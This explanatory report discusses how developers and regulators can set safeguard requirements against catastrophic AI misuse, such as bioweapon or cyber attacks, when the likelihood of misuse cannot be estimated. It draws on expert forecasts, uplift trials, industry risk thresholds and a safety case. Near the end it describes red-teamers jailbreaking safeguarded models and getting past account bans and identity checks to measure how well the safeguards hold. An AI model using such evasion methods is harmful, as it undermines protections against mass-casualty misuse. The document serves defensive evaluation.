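# Setting Safeguard Requirements for Catastrophic AI Misuse When No Probability Can Be Estimated

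## What a safeguard requirement is and why probability matters to it

A safeguard requirement states what the protections on an artificial intelligence (AI) system must achieve, against whom, and under what conditions. The companies that build the most capable AI models need such requirements because a model that helps a virologist with legitimate experiments can probably also help someone who wants to cause mass casualties. Before releasing a model like that, the developer has to say how strong its safeguards must be, in terms specific enough for engineers to build to and for others to test against.

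Safeguard requirements are usually risk-based, which means they are set by comparing the estimated likelihood and severity of harm with a level that society will tolerate. For catastrophic misuse of AI, there may be no reliable estimate of likelihood. A developer or regulator can then set a scenario-based requirement, under which safeguards must withstand a specified attack regardless of how likely anyone is to attempt it. Engineering codes for reactors, dams and buildings contain many such requirements.

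### Catastrophic misuse and the safeguards against it

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Where "mass" begins is a matter of choice, and California has made that choice in law. Under California's SB 53 (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group adopted the same limits. Others draw the line much higher. The UK's National Risk Register reserves "catastrophic" for events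 with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025), in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, points out. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.)

California's definition is broader than misuse, because it also covers crimes that a model commits without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. The legislature set numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, so a developer can't tell from the definition how probable a 50-casualty attack must be before the risk counts as material.

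Developers have five main kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. Input and output filters block dangerous material in what users type and what the model produces. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, so the developer can suspend someone who keeps returning to dangerous subjects. Vetted access restricts the most hazardous abilities to people the developer has reason to trust. Security of model weights keeps thieves from copying the model's numerical parameters. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

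None of these is reliable alone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends considering them in layers. Casper thinks a developer who uses all of them well can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though never perfectly so. He also says nobody can maximise a model's useful abilities without enabling some harmful ones. A developer who wanted no risk at all would have to withhold much of what makes the model useful, so someone has to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

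The UK government's AI Security Institute puts that decision at the start of its guidance. The first of five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to state the requirement, and developers can often get one by rewriting a usage policy. "Users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyber attacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for malicious cyber attacks". The rewriting moves the duty from the user to the developer. The Institute advises adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. (Its guidance leaves out theft of the weights, which SB 53 covers separately.)

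### Uplift and capability thresholds

A weak model needs no special protection if the people it might help could do as well with a search engine. The relevant quantity is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it by experiment. Some participants attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others attempt it with the model's help, and the uplift ratio is

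U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means it multiplies performance by five. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this result calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has turned someone incapable of the harm into a viable threat. They also want the AI to attempt the task alone, to show whether the human contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so all such experiments use safe proxy tasks. This is their weak point, because success on a proxy does not always predict success on the real task.

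Uplift also depends on who is using the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their lack of expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into a working operation. Insiders can bypass the checks that safeguards rely on. States are already highly capable, so they gain less in relative terms, but a modest gain in a programme with specialists and laboratories may matter more in absolute terms. A single uplift figure for a model therefore leaves out most of what a developer needs to know, and a safeguard requirement has to specify the type of attacker it addresses.

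A safeguard requirement also has to name a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the tools already available. SB 53 builds in such a baseline by excluding harm from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If the baseline rises with every competitor's release, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

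Most developers turn these measurements into capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define these as predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. One example is the ability to give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are practical because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capabilities are sources of risk and should not be mistaken for risk itself. Evaluators cannot tell from a test score who will try to misuse the model or how much harm would follow.

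A capability threshold also determines only when stronger safeguards are required. How strong they must be is a separate judgment, which company policies tend to express in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Deciding what is sufficient requires an account of risk.

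### Risk as three questions

The standard account comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which grew out of the authors' work on nuclear power and other hazardous industries. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible event then gives a triplet: a scenario s, its likelihood p and the damage x. The risk is the whole list,

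R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as probability times consequence, because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They called a list of scenarios and their damage, without likelihoods, a hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than in the *Queen Elizabeth*. Safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never eliminate it. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk for its benefits, after comparing it with the other options and their costs.

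That comparison depends heavily on the middle term. Take an invented case, and for simplicity multiply after all. An attack would do $1 billion of damage. A new filter would stop nine such attacks in ten and costs $9 million a year, counting the legitimate users it turns away. If p is the chance of the attack in any one year without the filter, the filter saves on average 0.9 × p × $1 billion a year. It earns its cost when

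0.9 × p × $1,000,000,000 > $9,000,000, which means p > 0.01

A developer who expects the attack more often than once in a hundred years should install the filter, and one who expects it less often should spend the money elsewhere. Without an estimate of p, the developer still knows what the attack is, how much damage it would do, how well the filter works and what it costs, but can't use this method to decide whether to install it. That would be true even if the filter cost ten times as much or a tenth as much. Knowing only the hazard, the developer could defend almost any expense because the damage would be so large, or almost any saving because the attack might never happen.

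### Known frequency, contested estimate, no usable estimate

Some likelihoods can be estimated better than others, and the easiest to estimate are those of events with a known frequency. For example, a power plant operator can estimate how often a turbine will trip by counting past trips at that plant and similar ones, then dividing by the total years of operation. Risk estimates in nuclear engineering often rely on historical failure rates like this.

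An estimate is contested when informed people use defensible methods and reach different figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, describes how to combine experts' judgments of how much AI raises risk above the level posed by attackers who use little or no AI. Contested estimates can still be useful. If one expert put the annual probability of the attack in the example above at one in 10 and another put it at one in 50, both would install the filter.

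We have no usable estimate when the plausible figures fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes and the evidence cannot narrow them. A range from one in 10 to one in 100,000 would not settle whether to require the filter. The same range might be good enough for a decision about a cheaper safeguard, so whether an estimate is usable depends on the decision as well as the evidence. Biological misuse seems to be the hard case. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made an illustrative calculation for cyber attacks, using parameters they set themselves, but found the biological evidence too thin to support a quantitative minimum standard.

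Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected the idea of "no usable estimate". They used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that has never happened. They argued that someone with too little data has nothing to use but probability. On this view, the developer should assign a probability to each possible frequency, take the average weighted by those probabilities, and act on that average.

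Two developers can apply this method to the filter and reach opposite decisions. One gives equal weight to probabilities of one in 10 and one in 100,000, gets an average of about one in 20, and installs the filter. The other gives the higher figure a weight of only 5 per cent, gets an average of about one in 200, and leaves the filter out. The choice of weights decided whether the filter was installed, but if the evidence is thin, little in it favours one weighting over the other. Kaplan and Garrick replied that two rational people with identical evidence must assign identical probabilities. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but it does not much help a regulator dealing with two real companies, each of which saves money by choosing the lower weight.

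Their objection does show, however, that a developer that leaves the filter out is acting as though the attack were rarer than once in a hundred years, even if it never wrote that number down.

### Risk-based and scenario-based requirements

A town council's rule for where to build pedestrian crossings is an everyday example of a risk-based requirement. The council counts the injuries at each junction over several years and builds a crossing wherever the rate exceeds the most it will tolerate. The rule works because accidents at junctions happen often enough for the council to measure their rate.

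Fire doors are an example of a scenario-based requirement. A door must hold back a standard test fire for, say, thirty minutes, and it faces the same test however likely a fire is in the building where it will be installed. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a scenario-based requirement starts from the hazard, which is the list of scenarios and the damage they would cause, without their likelihoods. But someone still had to choose thirty minutes rather than ten or a hundred and twenty, and a sense of how fires usually go may well have influenced that choice.

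Engineers call the laboratory's kind of test deterministic analysis, a pass-or-fail check of a system against fixed scenarios and criteria that does not calculate how likely the scenarios are. Touzet and colleagues contrast it with probabilistic analysis, which estimates the likelihood of everything that might go wrong. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use both. They doubt that the strong form of deterministic analysis is possible for AI yet. Engineers design a reactor from components they understand, but developers train a model on data and cannot fully explain its internal workings, so they cannot yet prove that it will never assist an attacker.

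A pass-or-fail test is less demanding than a proof, but calling it "deterministic" can still mislead, because the pass mark may itself be a probability. An AI system may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so a sensible pass mark might be a limit on the share of attempts that succeed. A scenario-based requirement can include this probability because it describes how the safeguards perform once a specified attack is under way. Developers can measure it by red-teaming, in which people with permission try to defeat the safeguards. No comparable experiment can measure how many people will attempt the attack.

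## Whether the likelihood of catastrophic AI misuse can be estimated

People who say that nobody can estimate the likelihood of catastrophic AI misuse may mean that no number can be given, or that experts can give numbers but nobody should rely on them. They may also mean that the numbers can show which of two safeguards reduces risk more, but not whether the remaining risk is below a set limit. On that last view, a developer can use estimates to choose between safeguards but needs another way to decide how much protection is enough.

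Several groups of researchers have published numerical estimates since 2025, so the claim that no number can be given is literally false. The dispute is about how far those estimates can be relied on.

### Why the likelihood is hard to estimate

AI risk modellers cannot check their models against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because the catastrophes they are trying to anticipate have not happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

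The absence of disasters is evidence too, but it is weak. Suppose the annual probability of an attack, p, is the same every year. The chance that n years pass without one is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians conventionally reject a value for the annual probability of catastrophe if it would give the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, three years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above 63 per cent. It would take about a thousand such years to rule out everything above 0.3 per cent. The probability also changes over time because developers release stronger models every few months.

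Attackers also respond to defences, so an estimate of a new safeguard's effect can be wrong even if it is based on perfect data about their past behaviour. Suppose ten attackers a year choose between two routes. Eight take route A, where one attempt in ten succeeds, and two take route B, where one in twenty succeeds. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 a year. If a new safeguard closes route A, an analyst who assumes that attackers won't change routes will expect 0.1 successes a year, a fall of 89 per cent. But if the eight switch to route B, the expected number is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, a fall of only 44 per cent.

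An attacker may also know things that the analyst doesn't, such as a weakness in a filter or the extent of their own laboratory skill, and will choose a route based on that knowledge. Even an analyst whose 10 per cent forecasts come true a tenth of the time can misjudge which route such an attacker will choose. If the analyst publishes the estimate, attackers can use it to look for the routes that the defender thought least worth guarding.

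Adaptation alone does not make estimation impossible. Burglars adapt to locks and alarms, but insurers still price burglary because they see enough burglaries to notice when the pattern changes. An analyst can also estimate how attackers would respond to each possible change in the defences. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but it adds many quantities to the model, each of which needs a value. An insurer can take those values from past claims. For catastrophic misuse they come mostly from expert judgment, so the estimate depends on several uncertain guesses instead of one.

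Risk estimates also include only the routes to disaster analysts have thought of. Several workshop participants suspected that many current risk models therefore give lower bounds on the risk. Cybersecurity has an established catalogue of attackers' techniques, but even there coverage is partial. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological or chemical misuse.

### Asking experts for the total

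The simplest way to estimate the likelihood of misuse is to ask people who might know. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that probability would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

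According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, the median expert put the annual probability at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

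Most of the experts were wrong about one question that has since been answered. They thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone relying on the median expert's answers would then have had to multiply the estimated risk by five, years earlier than those answers had implied.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a much wider range of harms. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic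 harm from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21.0 per cent if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12 per cent with "pragmatic" extra precautions.

The confidence interval around the 21.0 per cent, which runs from 15.1 to 27.5, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. A panel ten times as large would give a much narrower interval, even if the new members knew no more than the old ones. The experts disagreed sharply about how probable catastrophe is, and Saeri and colleagues present the averages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

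If the risk is the same each year, 21 per cent over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, some fifteen times the 0.3 per cent in the epidemic study. But the two studies estimated different things. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions, and their category ranges from lone attackers to national programmes for autonomous weapons. A cyber attack that caused losses above that threshold but killed nobody would count in their study but not in the epidemic study. The figures therefore can't be used to check each other, and neither gives a developer the probability that someone will misuse a particular model.

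### Building the total from its parts

Other researchers break the question into smaller ones. Murray and colleagues, who developed *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, estimate the annual harm from a type of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further, into the chance of completing each step of the attack. They start with values for attackers without AI, then ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from two public cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They then draw random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

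SaferAI built nine such models of cyber attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The process was so slow and expensive that it covered only one scenario in full, ransomware against a small business. The researchers also tried using language models in place of the experts, and these gave similar probabilities but more conservative figures for the number of attackers and the damage. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, point out that this approach is circular, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind as the one being assessed.

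Dividing the estimate into parts gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier to answer, and lets a reader see which answer most affects the total. But small errors in the answers compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the figure is nearly 8 per cent. Most risk models also treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten.

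A critic could reasonably prefer to ask experts for the total and let them account for these connections themselves. If attacks prove profitable, for instance, more people will attempt them, and a model with a fixed number of attackers leaves this out. But two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and nobody can tell from the totals alone. Researchers have not yet shown which method gives better estimates for AI. SaferAI has not checked its own figures against real incidents and advises against basing decisions on them until someone does.

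Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* relates the results of capability tests to the risk of a biological attack. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run a forecasting survey for it, and he also co-authored the study by Williams and colleagues.

The two works are therefore not independent, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right. Researchers who share evidence and assumptions may well reach similar numbers even if the assumptions are wrong.

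### What a laboratory trial could measure

Some of the factors that determine the likelihood can be measured. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

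Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, which would mean that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed. That ratio is fragile because only nine people succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates. They calculated afterwards that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

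The researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. The model estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even if they did not finish.

A developer cannot determine how strong safeguards should be from an interval like this. If the true ratio is 0.74, AI hinders novices, and restricting their access would make them more successful. If it is 1, a safeguard against novices would inconvenience legitimate users with no benefit. If it is 2.62, AI more than doubles novices' success rate on a typical task, which could justify considerable expense on safeguards. A developer who dropped the safeguards because the trial found "no significant difference"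 would be mistaking a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there is none. Even an exact ratio would not settle the decision, because it must be multiplied by a baseline risk, and the trial could not measure how many people would attempt an attack or get through the stages it left out, such as obtaining materials.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training could use LLMs to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The practical work seems to have been the obstacle in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That obstacle may not last as models improve and people get better at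 using them.

The trial also offered a rare chance to test forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the outcome with predictions made beforehand by 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The generalists were closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest away, at 30 and 40 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking may not be reliable, but in this case expertise in virology did not guarantee a good forecast.

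The same people estimated the probability that humans, deliberately or by accident, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. If a safeguard halved the probability of such an outbreak, and the outbreak would kill exactly 100,000 people, the safeguard would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at the lower figure and 500 at the higher. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

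### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of quantification can accept nearly all of this. Their best argument is that developers should write down their assumptions so that other people can challenge them, since even a developer who gives no number acts as though the likelihood were above or below some level. Outsiders can ask a company to justify an estimate of 50 attackers a year and a 2 per cent success rate, but they have little to argue with if it says only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

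SaferAI's researchers use the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as a precedent. It was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of individual parts. Critics attacked the figures, and the American regulator partly withdrew its support for them in 1979. But the study had also found that much of the danger came from combinations of minor faults, and such a combination led to the accident at Three Mile Island later that year. The study was therefore useful even though its overall probability estimates were unreliable. However, its analysts could count component failures, and AI modellers have much less data of that kind.

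Experts can partly address the complaint about false precision by giving ranges. An expert who says "between 0.01 and 1 per cent" gives the developer both her estimate and a sense of how uncertain she is. If the developer would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it can use the estimate without narrowing it.

Estimates can also improve with new evidence. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The range of answers also narrowed, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's predictions, so some of the agreement may be imitation. Parry and colleagues had also asked how the forecasters would react to future results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without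 it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. A developer could use answers like these to decide in advance which findings would warrant stronger safeguards.

Updates are hard to rely on because they are slow. The trial took place in summer 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, by which time users had newer models. Workshop participants wanted modellers to revise their estimates whenever a much more capable model or a new kind of attack appears, but worried that there were too few people and too little money for this work.

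### What kind of estimate the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that estimates can help to rank options but cannot yet show that a risk is below a limit. In the example of the two routes, the analyst who ignored switching and the one who allowed for it would both close route A before route B, although their estimates of the benefit differed by a factor of two. Jackson and colleagues likewise point out that two models could give different estimates of the damage and still identify the same precaution as best. But even the ranking could be wrong if attackers could switch to a route that the analyst had left out.

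Ranking options by risk requires only that errors in the estimates affect the options in roughly the same way, but showing that a risk is below a limit requires an accurate estimate of the risk itself. If a regulator set the limit at 0.1 per cent a year, more than a quarter of the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues would have put the risk of an outbreak well below it and more than half would have put it above, so whether the developer passed would depend on which forecasters the regulator asked.

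An estimate that covers only some of the possible attacks can show that a system's risk is above the limit, but not that it is below, because the missing attacks could raise the total above it. Even a finding that the risk is above the limit depends on sound estimates for the attacks included, and those may be too high. The median forecaster predicted five times as many successes with AI as the trial found.

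The more useful estimates are conditional and come with a range. A developer can estimate how much further a novice gets with a particular model, how often a specified attack defeats a particular filter, or how much the risk would change if the model became more capable. Researchers can test some of these estimates within months and correct those that are wrong. There is more data on cyber misuse than on biological misuse because smaller cyberattacks happen often and leave records, although the records seldom show whether AI was involved. In both fields, estimates of how many people will attempt a catastrophic attack still rest on judgment.

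## Requirements derived from a tolerable level of risk

To derive a safeguard requirement from a tolerable level of risk, a developer or regulator chooses a severity, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and sets the highest frequency of such attacks that society will tolerate. They then estimate how often these attacks would succeed if the model had no safeguards. If the estimate is above the limit, the safeguards must prevent enough attacks to bring the frequency down to the limit. For example, if the limit is one attack in 10,000 years and the estimate is one in 100 years, the safeguards must prevent at least 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed.

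In risk management, a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of a given severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) points out that a regulator can set these thresholds in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, for every kind of danger. Capability thresholds written separately for biology and hacking may allow far more risk from one than from the other without anyone noticing.

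Attacks vary in size, so the effect of a threshold depends on how it measures severity. A limit on average annual damage would count 1,000 frauds a year of $1 million each the same as a 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 billion attack. A limit on the probability of losing more than $1 billion in one attack would not cover the frauds. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the damage from cyber attacks probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. Someone concerned with catastrophe would do better to limit the probability of exceeding a given loss.

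A regulator must also decide which risks to count together. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90. An AI regulator must also decide whether to count the risks from different companies together. If each of five developers is allowed to add a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the public may face a risk of five in 10,000 a year.

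For dangers that exist already, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the risk that AI adds, because a developer might be unable to meet a limit on the total risk. The median forecaster put the annual risk of a major man-made epidemic at 0.3 per cent, and if it is already that high, no safeguard on an AI model can bring it down to one in 10,000. They want the limit in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines, so two companies could report different added risks for the same model.

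### Numerical limits in other industries

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and as "broadly acceptable" if the risk is below one in a million.

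Engineers check limits like these by working from the failure rates of components, as the Reactor Safety Study did, because waiting for accidents would take too long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set their limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy. Perhaps as a result, many use the same limit of one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some difference is reasonable because the activities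 differ, but a developer who borrowed the British figure could accept a probability of catastrophe 100,000 times as high as one who borrowed the Swiss figure.

Weighing harms against benefits might give a better answer for AI, since no other industry offers quite the same benefits. Maritime regulators tried a version of this. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death it causes, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

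Some regulators set two limits on risk. Under *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes for sites with major accident hazards, a risk above the upper limit is intolerable, and operators must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators who have only just got below the upper limit must therefore keep adding protection until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below the lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable, and operators can usually rely on established good practice. The scheme began in the nuclear industry, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries.

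### Whether a risk threshold should decide a release

A developer could estimate a model's risk before release, compare it with the risk threshold, and hold the model back if the estimate was too high. Koessler and colleagues call this using the threshold directly, and it is the most common use in other industries. The developer could also use the risk threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. The developer would work out in advance how capable a model could become before its risk exceeded the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. At release, it would need to test only the model's capabilities and safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new protections.

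Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. Direct use also gives a company a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, since it knows which figure would permit the release. Indirect use weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. Koessler and colleagues would still allow direct use as a check, in case a capability threshold turns out to be wrong or out of date. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but never to be the sole basis for them. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

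Two of the same researchers repeated this advice to the American government. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-1, recommended that developers decide whether to deploy a model by comparing its estimated risk with a threshold. Schuett, Williams and colleagues replied in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that the estimates were too unreliable for that decision. They suggested that developers deploy a model only if it lacked the dangerous capabilities or had adequate safeguards, and use risk thresholds mainly to define those conditions.

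Indirect use still depends on the uncertain estimate. Someone has to estimate how many novices will attempt a dangerous task to decide how strong the safeguards must be on a model that can help them with it. They do so earlier, when no release date is at stake and outsiders have time to object, which is an advantage. But once the capability threshold is in place, people may treat it as a technical fact and forget the guess behind it.

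Developers may also skip the estimate. Jackson and colleagues criticize phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for identifying a danger without giving an enforceable quantity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's framework zero for quantitative risk tolerance. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no probability for it.

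### From red-teaming to expected harm

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Redwood Research, MATS and MIT collaborated on a safety case for a hypothetical developer, which helps show how the whole calculation might work for AI. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system can be used safely for a given purpose, and gives the evidence for each step. AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, says the aim was to connect measurements of safeguards to decisions about release.

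*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them. The developer pays red-teamers more the more their results weaken its safety case, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfil against the time they spent evading safeguards.

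Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for other weaknesses. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a delay to their recorded time. A second team estimates how long that delay should be by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust this estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use.

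The developer then feeds these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It calculates the expected annual harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which the developer compares with the threshold.

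In this model, safeguards reduce risk by wasting the attacker's time. If an attacker makes r requests at a rate of Q a day, and evading the safeguards for that many requests takes E(r) days, then

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

In an invented example, an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so a model without safeguards would provide them all in 20 days. Red-teamers find that evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, so the attacker would need 80 days to reach the same chance of success.

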